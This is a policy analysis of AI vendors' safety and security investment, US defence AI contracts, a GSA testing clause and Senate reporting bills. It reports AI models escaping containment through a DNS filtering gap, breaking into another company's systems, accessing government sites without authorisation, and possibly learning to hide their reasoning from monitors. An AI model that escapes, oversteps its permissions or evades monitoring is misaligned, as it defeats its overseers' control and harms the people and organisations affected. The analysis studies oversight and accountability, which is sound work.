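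OpenAI's own account suggests some of what it had left out. Before the breach, it mainly monitored the activities it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use software tools. Afterwards it extended the monitoring, isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of standing access rights. It also suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new rules, the monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

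Isolating untrusted code and limiting access rights are old practices in computer security, and OpenAI began tightening both within weeks of the breach, so ignorance of the remedy had not been the obstacle. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays probably matter more than engineers' salaries to a company competing to develop AI first, and they would not appear in a survey of safety budgets.

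A second failure followed on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and OpenAI's kill switch then failed. The company paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. It had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

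OpenAI had been strengthening its containment for weeks by then, so the escape suggests that containment is difficult, since a capable model can get out through a single gap that the engineers miss. The kill switch is harder to excuse, because a company can test a stop command by issuing it. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI described how it could withdraw a released model, as it had done in 2025, but unlike Z.ai, it did not report having run a full live emergency drill.

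By November OpenAI had changed its system again. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the network, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's own announcement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The company now requires a review before a model passes from researchers to other staff, and another before release.

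The pauses are evidence against the simplest criticism of vendors, that they won't give up anything for safety. OpenAI stopped valuable training twice, and in late September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI worried about unauthorised behaviour. But OpenAI took most of these steps after a public failure, when doing nothing had become riskier, so they are better evidence of how it responds to an incident than of how much it would have spent to prevent one.

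The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its findings do not cover OpenAI's later unilateral pauses. Some of what vendors have done since is also not public. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported in August that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures.

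### People who left

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

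People who resign often know things that outsiders don't, and they give up good jobs to say them. But they are self-selected, and some may leave because they think nobody should build the technology, however much the company spends on testing. The silence of those who stay proves little either. Kahn reported in 2024 that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never enforced the clause and was removing it.

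Anthropic's legal structure gives its directors more room than most to spend on safety at the expense of profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. This duty does not specify how much the company must spend on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would be natural in a document addressed to investors. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to what the company spends.

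### What the research has and hasn't achieved

The companies publish a good deal of safety research, some of it unflattering. OpenAI has published work on training agents to report their own misbehaviour. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI said it had fixed the affected part of the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. A vendor interested only in appearances would probably not have disclosed the mistake.

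Even without such accidents, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives or goals accurately, according to research by Anthropic and others cited by Fortune. OpenAI's monitors therefore also examine the model's internal activity and actions. More computing power would let them check more of each, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

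The best evidence that some of this work is simply hard comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Anthropic has had a team working on it for years. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language were working better, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

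A military buyer can't yet pay a vendor to examine a model's internals and certify what it will do, because no method for this exists. A well-funded company made a sustained effort to develop one and did not succeed. Ten times the effort might have worked, but nothing in Lindsey's account suggests that money was the main constraint. His announcement also fits the theory that companies underfund basic research, since the team has moved towards work with a quicker return. However, the difficulty he describes would be a good reason for a university team to make the same move.

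### Microsoft and the stolen key

The best-documented case of a vendor neglecting security while supplying the US government involves Microsoft's email service rather than AI. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the messages of American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated serious incidents for the government, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

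When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so they could forge passes. Because of a separate flaw, the company's business email service accepted the forged passes too. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier, but it replaced these keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021, after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still in use.

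The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed activity logs that it had paid extra for. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have those logs. Microsoft later said publicly that it had probably worked out how the hackers got the key. It told the board in November 2023 that this account was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. This comparison makes the report unusually strong evidence, because it shows that the precautions were known, practical and affordable for a company in the same business. Microsoft's total security spending would have suggested that it was investing enough, since in August 2021, the same year it stopped replacing the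 keys, it had promised to spend $20 billion on security over five years.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security programme.

On the day Smith testified, ProPublica published Renee Dudley's investigation *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security* (2024), about an earlier flaw. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist, told her that in 2016 he had found a weakness in software that lets employees sign in once to both their office network and their cloud accounts. A hacker who had already taken over a customer's sign-in server could use the weakness to impersonate anyone in the organisation and leave little trace. Harris wanted Microsoft to advise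 customers to turn off single sign-on until it had a permanent fix. Harris said colleagues refused, partly because a public warning might hurt the company's chances of winning a very large federal cloud contract. He privately warned the New York Police Department, which turned the feature off. Russian hackers later exploited the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020 and reached several federal agencies.

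Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority, and that it had reviewed the issue several times and its assessment matched the industry consensus. Its security staff had reasoned that the weakness did not cross a security boundary, because a hacker first needed control of the customer's server. This is a serious argument, since a security team gets a great many reports and can't treat them all as urgent. Harris had also gone to work for CrowdStrike, a competitor. Interviews with his colleagues support his account, but the claim about the federal contract is less certain than the board's findings about the key because it concerns people's private thinking.

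### From email to AI

The theft of the key closely resembles the theft of a model's weights, because in both cases every customer depends on a secret held by the vendor and cannot see how well the vendor guards it. Key management, access rights and logging work in much the same way whether a server holds email or a language model, and Microsoft is one of the companies that will put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Microsoft was large and profitable and had government customers, yet it neglected precautions that its competitors took, so an AI vendor's wealth and reputation are not enough to show that it has taken such precautions.

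The parallel is weaker for verification. The board could compare Microsoft's handling of keys with established practice elsewhere, but there is no comparable standard for showing that a language model will summarise intelligence correctly in a crisis, so an investigator would struggle to say which missing test a careful vendor would have run. Market position also differs, because federal agencies depended heavily on Microsoft's office software, whereas the Pentagon already buys models from several vendors and can threaten to move work between them. Finally, a single case, chosen because it went badly, cannot show how often vendors behave this way.

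### Too little money, or hard work?

There is fairly good evidence that vendors do too little in advance to secure their systems. Microsoft stopped replacing keys while other cloud companies had better controls, and OpenAI tightened familiar safeguards only after its models had broken into another company. Both had the money to act earlier but apparently were unwilling to accept the outages and delays that came with the work. A larger security budget would not have helped much if managers still put uninterrupted service or faster research first.

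The evidence can't show whether limited progress in verifying what models will do is due to underspending or to the difficulty of the problem. The most direct sign of underspending is OpenAI's refusal to give the Superalignment team more chips, though nobody knows whether the team's experiments would have worked. Anthropic's interpretability team is the most direct sign that the problem is hard, but a much larger effort hasn't been tried. Both explanations could be true, because a company has less reason to pay for research that may fail, especially if its rivals would share the benefit.

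Better disclosure would reduce the uncertainty. A buyer would learn less from headcounts than from asking each vendor which security and testing proposals its staff made in the past year, which ones managers turned down, and whether the reason was cost, delay or doubt that the work would succeed.

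## What do current contracts and rules require of AI vendors?

A government can make disclosure a condition of purchase, and American contracts and procurement rules already require AI vendors to provide a lot of information. But they mostly leave the vendor to gather it and judge whether it is complete. The main exception is a civilian agency's proposal to test live systems itself. Contractors were still arguing over the proposal's wording in August 2026.

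### The 2025 defence contracts

Until September 2026, outsiders knew the Pentagon's four prototype agreements of July 2025 mainly from press releases. That month, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drawing on more than 400 pages of documents it had sued to obtain. The government had heavily redacted many of the documents.

The Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all contain an "information sharing" provision. Under it, the Pentagon can give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy.

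Sharing test data should help vendors find faults that civilian users would never come across. But once a vendor has practised on a set of questions, its score on them is no longer good evidence of how the model will do on new ones. If the Pentagon has 1,000 satellite pictures in which analysts have marked every vehicle, it could hand over 600 and keep 400 for its own checks. The advice on strategy is harder to defend, since a company that sells frontier models benefits when its customer adopts them quickly.

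The vendors must also hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies can foresee coming developments and help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This is fair, because a vendor's staff work with a new model months before any customer does.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on these forecasts creates a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and stressed risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. Her arms race example is a good one, because a customer who fears falling behind will buy more. Her other example is weaker after a summer in which OpenAI's models broke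 into another company's systems. A warning that models may escape control is also not obviously self-serving, because it gives a customer a reason to delay a purchase. But a vendor could leave out its worst finding and still meet the requirement, and an official listening to the briefing could not easily distinguish its forecast from an honest one.

OpenAI amended its agreement on 27 February 2026 to cover classified networks. Under the amendment, the company will place engineers inside the military, including at the commands that run operations, to help staff use its system. These engineers can see failures the company would otherwise never learn about, but they work for the company that would lose most from a bad report.

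The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing how the monitoring works could help an enemy evade it. Naming the body that does the monitoring would be much less risky, and it would tell the public whether anyone other than OpenAI and the office using the system is involved. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

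Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. This explanation is plausible, since negotiators often drop demands from early drafts, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the contract is redacted. Such a request is not necessarily reckless. A model that won't describe a chest wound to an army medic is faulty, and the Pentagon would be right to want that fixed. But a general instruction to refuse less is dangerous because it would also remove refusals that the vendor had included for good reason.

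### Speed and alignment

The contracts operate under a defence strategy that favours speed. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memo containing the line "speed wins". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence act, also quotes his judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far a model pursues the aims its makers and users intend.

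Hegseth's ranking is probably right for much office software. If a tool saves staff an hour a day and its mistakes are easy to correct, delaying it six months for extra testing could do more harm than the mistakes would. The ranking is much less convincing for a model that recommends targets, because six months of testing might reveal an error that kills people. A single ranking for the whole department doesn't account for this difference. Vendors can also see from it what their customer values, and a company that asks for another three months of testing now has reason to fear losing the work to one that doesn't.

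According to Basumallik and colleagues, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026 gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors. It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which he must then review every year.

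Buying from several vendors lets the government move work away from one that performs badly, but it also requires more testing. If eight vendors each released four models a year, the Pentagon's testers would have to assess a new model about every eleven days. The department can add models quickly and still test them carefully only if it has enough testers or limits each model's first users to low-risk work.

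### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon over the same kind of extension to classified networks that OpenAI signed, but refused to sign unless the contract prohibited the use of its models for domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected those terms. It later announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use", a standard that sets no limits beyond those in the law.

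A good argument for Anthropic's position is that the law may permit uses for which a model is not reliable enough, and the vendor knows most about its reliability. The government can also change an internal policy more easily than a contract. On the Pentagon's side, an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for its military decisions. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software won't refuse an order because its maker objects to the mission.

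In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned its services from government use. A federal judge overturned that decision in August, according to The Intercept, but in October Vincent described the dispute as ongoing and the relationship as "sharply fractured".

Other vendors could learn from this that safeguards are expensive. Suppose a company sells $500 million a year to the government and thinks that insisting on a safeguard carries a 10 per cent chance of a six-month ban. The expected loss is $25 million, not counting the cost of the safeguard itself. The August ruling reduces that figure, because vendors now know that a court may lift a ban. But the ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to choose Anthropic for its next contract.

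OpenAI's spokesman told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement forbids the Pentagon to use its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, control autonomous weapons or automate high-stakes decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it had rejected from Anthropic. The exact wording may explain this, since a clause that merely restates existing law places no new limits on the Pentagon. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, doubts that such limits restrict the Pentagon much, because the same companies had already signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for it. Vendors can conclude from the two cases that walking away is dangerous, but not that the Pentagon punishes every safeguard.

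Anthropic also had more bargaining power than the ban suggests, because the military evidently found its models hard to replace. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using them in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's order.

The same war showed that a vendor may not know how the military uses its model. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A vendor without that knowledge can't enforce a contractual ban on certain uses or learn from the model's failures. To get it, the vendor would need access to usage records, or an inspector whom both sides trusted to read them.

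Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about permitted uses. Neither side made demands about how much the company spends on security or testing, so vendors can still do more of both without offending the Pentagon. The risk comes when a test shows that a model is unfit for a job the customer wants it to do, and the vendor must decide whether to put that in the contract.

### A right to test the live system

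The strongest proposed check on vendors' claims is a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which the General Services Administration published in March 2026. It would let the government run automated tests on an AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks". The tests would cover the system as deployed to government users, and the contractor would have to supply the tools for running them. The government would not have to show the contractor the test questions.

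Testing the live system would catch changes that a test before purchase cannot. If an agency asked it the same 2,000 questions every month, the agency would notice when an update cut the share of correct answers from 94 to 88 per cent. Keeping the questions secret would stop a vendor from preparing its model for them.

The March draft also covered updates. Before withdrawing a model, the contractor would have to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. If the contractor found that a change had materially weakened the system's safeguards or made its answers less truthful, it would have seven days to report the change. The government could suspend use of the system until the contractor had dealt with the system's performance problems.

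Less helpfully for safety, the same draft would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA added that this did not require retraining the model, so refusals that came from training could apparently have stayed. But a vendor would have had to switch off any separate filter that enforced its own rules. Vendors would have lost control of some safeguards while remaining responsible for how the system behaved.

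After complaints from industry, the agency published a revised draft on 17 June. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the draft keeps the testing right but drops the ban on policy-based refusals and a licence for the government to use the system for "any lawful" purpose. It now covers only language models that process government data, and exempts those built into common products such as word processors.

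Under the revision, contractors also need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary. The government could therefore question the system as often as it liked but could not require access to its internals. Questioning is enough to measure how often a model misreads a regulation, but it is a poor way to find a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour only when a particular phrase appears, because the testers would have to guess the phrase.

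The contractor owes the government the cost of removing the system only if it breaches the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require truthful and politically neutral answers, and then fails to correct the problem after written notice. A contracting officer would cap this penalty at a percentage of the contract's value. If the clause covered a deal like the one that gave agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each, a 50 per cent cap would limit the penalty to 50 cents per agency. Weak protection of model weights would not trigger the penalty.

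Contractors raised some fair objections. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) point out that no current language model can guarantee truthful answers, so a contractor could break an absolute rule without being careless. Many contractors also build on a model they didn't develop. They can't see its training data, and the coalition says the large developers won't negotiate their standard terms. It suggests that the agency negotiate terms with the developers itself and give contractors a list of approved models, which would put the duty on the companies able to carry it out.

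The software trade group BSA wants widely available tests to replace "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". The objection has some merit, because a vendor can't easily fix a fault without seeing the question that revealed it. But a vendor can also train for a widely available test, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well the system answers other questions. The June draft is a reasonable compromise. It lets the government keep its tests secret until it uses a result to act against the contractor for bias, when it must explain the basis for its decision.

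The clause was not final in June. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), sets a 3 August deadline for comments before the agency takes any further action, such as formal rulemaking. Even a final clause would apply only to contracts that GSA administers, and the Pentagon made its prototype agreements itself.

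### What Congress has ordered

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to work with industry and academia to develop a security framework for AI systems. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework must cover insider threats, the poisoning of training data and tampering by adversaries. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing regulations, or take similar action, to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it to follow the framework.

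Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of greater security against the downside of "slowing down" AI, and lets it decide how strict the framework will be. The comparison is sensible, but the official responsible for making it has already announced that speed takes priority. The department's progress report to Congress was due by 16 June 2026.

Section 1533 concerns whether the models work. It creates a team, led by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to design a standard assessment for the models the department uses and guidelines for those it may buy. The department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team. The team must finish the assessment framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must complete its assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028, about two years after the act became law. By then, vendors will probably have replaced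 most of the models in use when the department formed the team.

A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. GenAI.mil qualifies with 1.7 million users, but a program that helps 40 officers choose targets would not, even though its mistakes could be far worse. Systems used only for research and testing are also exempt. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the most powerful systems may have few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

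A threshold has some merit when testers are scarce, but the number of users is a poor measure of risk. Under another part of Section 1533, the team must vary the level of assessment with the risk of the final use. The team could therefore choose to examine the small targeting program, but Congress has made the assessment compulsory only for the popular one.

The choice of leader is also awkward because the officer's own organisation made the 2025 awards. Congress can partly compensate for this through the briefings the department must give within 30 days of each major milestone.

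Section 1535 of the act sets up a committee of senior officials to prepare for much more capable AI. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on how the department should evaluate such systems and reduce their risks. The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires only that it meet once every three months.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could add duties. In July 2026, the House and Senate versions contained provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, on competition among AI vendors, and on human responsibility for autonomous weapons. Lawmakers may drop some of these provisions, as they dropped an attempt to override state AI laws shortly before passing the previous year's act.

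### Two Senate bills

Two bills from 2026 would place duties on the vendors themselves. On 2 June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would apply to any company that develops or provides a frontier model for the Pentagon, whatever the size of the contract. The Pentagon would have to add a reporting clause to new contracts and, within 90 days, to existing ones.

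Under the bill, a vendor would have 72 hours after discovery to report the theft of model weights, an attempt by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information, a supply-chain compromise or the corruption of its data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, including deception and unauthorised action. The duty would cover every model the company develops, including those it does not sell to the Pentagon. If the bill had been law in September 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape of its internal research model within a week.

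The deadlines start only when the vendor discovers something, so, like the duty to warn in *Boyle*, they have no effect on a vendor that never looks. A vendor that searches hard will send the Pentagon a long list and may seem the riskier supplier. The bill sets no penalty for reporting late, though a vendor that ignored the clause would breach its contract.

S. 4656 would require testing as well as reporting. Before the Pentagon used AI in operations to support lethal targeting or cyber attacks, for example, it would have to complete realistic developmental and operational testing, including under attack "where feasible". A very senior official would have to confirm in writing that the application met the requirements. That official could come under pressure to approve a system quickly, and the bill would not require testing by anyone outside the department. But a named person would be responsible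 for the decision, and the department would have to tell Congress what tests it had run, normally 15 days before it first used that category of AI.

In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that the bill has the same deadlines of 72 hours for incidents such as the theft of weights and seven days for serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour. Vendors would also have to describe their security practices and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

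This bill covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, so its coverage depends on how a deal's worth is measured. OpenAI's prototype agreement has a stated value of $200 million, which would put it far above the threshold, but the government had committed only roughly $2 million of that by March 2026. A threshold also leaves out young companies with small contracts, which may have the weakest security. An amendment drafted for the U.S. House (2026) in June relies on voluntary guidance about insider threats. This would spare small vendors the paperwork, but careless vendors could ignore the guidance.

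Regular certification is the most useful addition in the Banks–Gillibrand bill, because it doesn't depend on the vendor first discovering an incident. Someone at the company would have to check every three months who has access to the model weights. A false certificate could also expose the vendor to triple damages under the False Claims Act if it knowingly lied to the government to get paid. The Pentagon would still rely on the vendor's own account unless it sent inspectors.

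None of these measures assigns the checking to a body independent of both the vendor and the government. CAISI tests frontier models under separate agreements with vendors, but none of the measures below makes payment conditional on its results. The vendor would initially pay the costs of reporting and could try to recover them through its prices.

| Duty | Who checks it | Who pays | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
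| Forecast the risks of future models (2025 defence contracts) | Pentagon officials who attend the briefings | The Pentagon, through the contract | None known from the released documents |
| Follow a security framework (section 1513) | The Pentagon, under rules it must write | Vendors at first | Depends on those rules |
| Assess AI systems with 500 or more users (section 1533) | A Pentagon team led by its chief AI officer | The Pentagon | None set for vendors |
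| Allow government tests of the live system (GSA draft) | The government | The government runs the tests; the contractor supplies the tools | For uncorrected bias or untruthfulness, termination and capped removal costs |
| Report incidents within 72 hours or seven days (S. 4656) | The Pentagon receives the reports | Vendors | None in the bill beyond ordinary contract remedies |
| Test high-risk uses before deployment (S. 4656) | A senior Pentagon official | The Pentagon | The system may not be used in operations |
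| Report incidents and certify security information every 90 days (Banks–Gillibrand bill) | The vendor certifies; the Pentagon receives the information | Vendors | Possible False Claims Act liability for knowing lies |

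## Which contract designs lead vendors to invest in safety?

A vendor that cares only about profit will spend another dollar on assurance if it expects to get more than a dollar back. A contract can raise that return by making careful vendors more likely to win the bid, by paying for the work or its results, by charging the vendor when the system fails, or by putting later orders at risk. Each method relies on something the buyer can observe, and the vendor's cheapest response is to supply only what the buyer observes.

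### Marks in the tender

Suppose a vendor has a 25 per cent chance of winning a contract that would bring it $50 million in profit. For $3 million, it could hire specialists to attack its model and then fix the weaknesses they found. If the buyer tests every bidder's system, and this work raises the vendor's chance of winning to 35 per cent, its expected profit from the contract rises by $5 million, which more than covers the cost of the work.

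Suppose another buyer cannot test the systems, so it asks each bidder for a document describing its safety process. A consultant will write a good one for $300,000. If the document alone raises the vendor's chance of winning to 35 per cent, the vendor will buy it and skip the safety work it describes, because doing that work would not raise the bid's score.

| Vendor's choice | Cost ($m) | Expected profit if the buyer marks documents ($m) | Expected profit if the buyer marks test results ($m) |
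|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Document only | 0.3 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Full assurance work | 3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

In the document, a vendor can truthfully describe a committee that meets every month to discuss risks, even if nobody on it has ever tried to make the model fail.

Even a good system for scoring bids on safety won't lead vendors to invest in it if the contract is too small. Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth $3 million only if the profit at stake is at least $30 million. Scoring safety in a $2 million contract, roughly what the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI by March 2026, would lead to very little safety work unless the vendor expected much larger orders to follow.

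The vendor's rivals can make the same calculation. If four equal competitors each spend $3 million, each again has a 25 per cent chance of winning, but any that stopped spending would fall behind. The buyer can then choose among four better-tested models. The vendors will try to recover the money through their prices, so the buyer probably pays for part of it.

A minimum requirement puts more of the vendor's money at stake than marks do. A vendor that fails it can't win, so the whole $12.5 million of expected profit depends on passing. The buyer only needs to observe whether each vendor has passed, but it must know enough about the technology to set a sensible level. The incentive also disappears once the vendor has passed. If a model that finds vehicles may miss at most 5 per cent of them, a vendor whose model misses 4.9 per cent has no reason to aim for 2 per cent. Marks for better results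 would give it a reason, so a tender can usefully combine the two.

When a contract's minimum requirement specifies an activity, vendors can much more easily meet it without improving anything. For example, if the buyer requires "adversarial testing", a vendor can comply by running weak attacks for an afternoon.

### Does competition produce research?

The economist Frank Lichtenberg (1986) asked why governments usually don't pay bidders for their proposals. In *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, he compared bidders to job applicants who use their education to prove their ability. An expensive proposal is evidence of a firm's ability only if a capable firm can produce it more cheaply than an incapable one, and if the firm bears at least part of the cost.

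A buyer can't use the $0.3 million document to tell sound models from unsound ones, because it costs every vendor the same. A demanding trial of the system could reveal the difference. Suppose a vendor gains $5 million by doing well in the trial, and the work needed to do well costs $3 million if its model is sound and $8 million if it is not. Only a vendor with a sound model will spend the money.

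Lichtenberg then measured how much research such competitions produced. He followed 187 large American companies from 1979 to 1984 and compared changes in each company's own research spending with changes in its sales to the government and to other customers. Companies that do more research may also win more contracts, and the comparison would then overstate how much contracts increase research. He therefore predicted each company's government sales from total federal purchases of the kinds of goods it sold, because no single company's research budget was likely to affect that total.

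On these estimates, an extra dollar of government sales led a company to spend 9.8 cents more of its own money on research, compared with 2.3 cents for a dollar of other sales. Most of the difference came from contracts that agencies awarded competitively, for which the figure was 42 cents. For other government contracts it was about 5 cents, too small to distinguish from zero. The true figure for competitive contracts could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5 and 80 cents. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) gives an equivalent figure of 54 cents from the version Lichtenberg published in 1988, which covered 169 contractors.

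None of the economic studies of procurement measures research on AI safety. They measure things like total company research, scientific papers and patents, so they can show that contracts attract private research money, but not that any of it would go to safety. Some of the money Lichtenberg counted was probably spent on bidding for contracts. He reports that a typical proposal for a large project ran to between 23,000 and 38,000 pages, and that five companies bidding for one programme submitted a total of 240,000 pages. A government that asks AI vendors for evidence of safety could easily get large amounts of paperwork written to win the contract.

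### What a fixed price pays for

A vendor with a fixed-price contract receives the same sum however much it spends on assurance. Each dollar it cuts from testing adds a dollar of profit, unless the cut later loses it a sale or leads to a claim for damages.

The price of a commercial product pays for the product as it stands and helps pay for research the vendor has already done. If an agency wants to know how a model behaves on the agency's own records, the vendor has no duty to find out, and no funding to do so, unless the price includes that study. When GSA bought ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, OpenAI would have had to fund any additional study itself.

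The buyer also has trouble finding out how much of the price went towards testing. Since 1994 American law has favoured commercial products wherever practicable, and Belenzon and Cioaca point out that sellers of these products don't have to submit certified data on their costs. This spares vendors a lot of accounting, which is one reason companies with no history of defence work are willing to sell to the Pentagon.

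The simplest remedy is for the buyer to pay for assurance separately. A buyer might pay $40 million for a year's access to a model and another $3.5 million for a programme of tests on military data. If the tests cost the vendor $3 million, it earns $500,000 by running them and no longer has to trade safety against profit. The contract can also require the vendor to hand over the results, which a buyer of the ordinary product would never see.

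Under this arrangement the buyer has to judge the quality of the work. Invoices list the hours worked, but not whether the vendor assigned its best engineers or its newest trainees. A vendor could also run 10,000 nearly identical attacks and report that its model resisted 9,990, so the buyer needs a specialist who can read the attacks, or the right to rerun a sample. A budget office looking for savings will also notice a separately priced item first, although someone then has to take responsibility for cutting it.

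### Reimbursing the vendor's own research

The Pentagon has long subsidised research that contractors choose for themselves, which it calls independent research and development. No contract requires this work, but a contractor can charge part of the cost as overhead on its defence contracts. Lichtenberg (1988), in *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment*, worked out how much of each extra dollar spent on this research the government effectively paid.

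In the mid-1980s, each major contractor negotiated an annual ceiling on the research costs it could recover from the Pentagon. Almost all of them spent more than their ceilings, so an extra dollar of research brought no reimbursement that year, but it did raise the contractor's ceiling in later years. Using records from 1985 and 1986 for about 275 contractors, Lichtenberg estimated that a 1 per cent rise in research spending eventually raised the ceiling by 0.75 per cent. Ceilings came to 70.7 per cent of research spending, so an extra dollar of research eventually raised the ceiling by about 53 cents. The Pentagon reimbursed 69.5 per cent of that amount, which matched its share of the contractors' sales. The long-run subsidy on an extra dollar of research was therefore 37 cents, or 41 cents when he included the cost of preparing bids.

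Lichtenberg says that his figures measure the size of the subsidy but not how much extra research it caused. A contractor might have done much of the work anyway.

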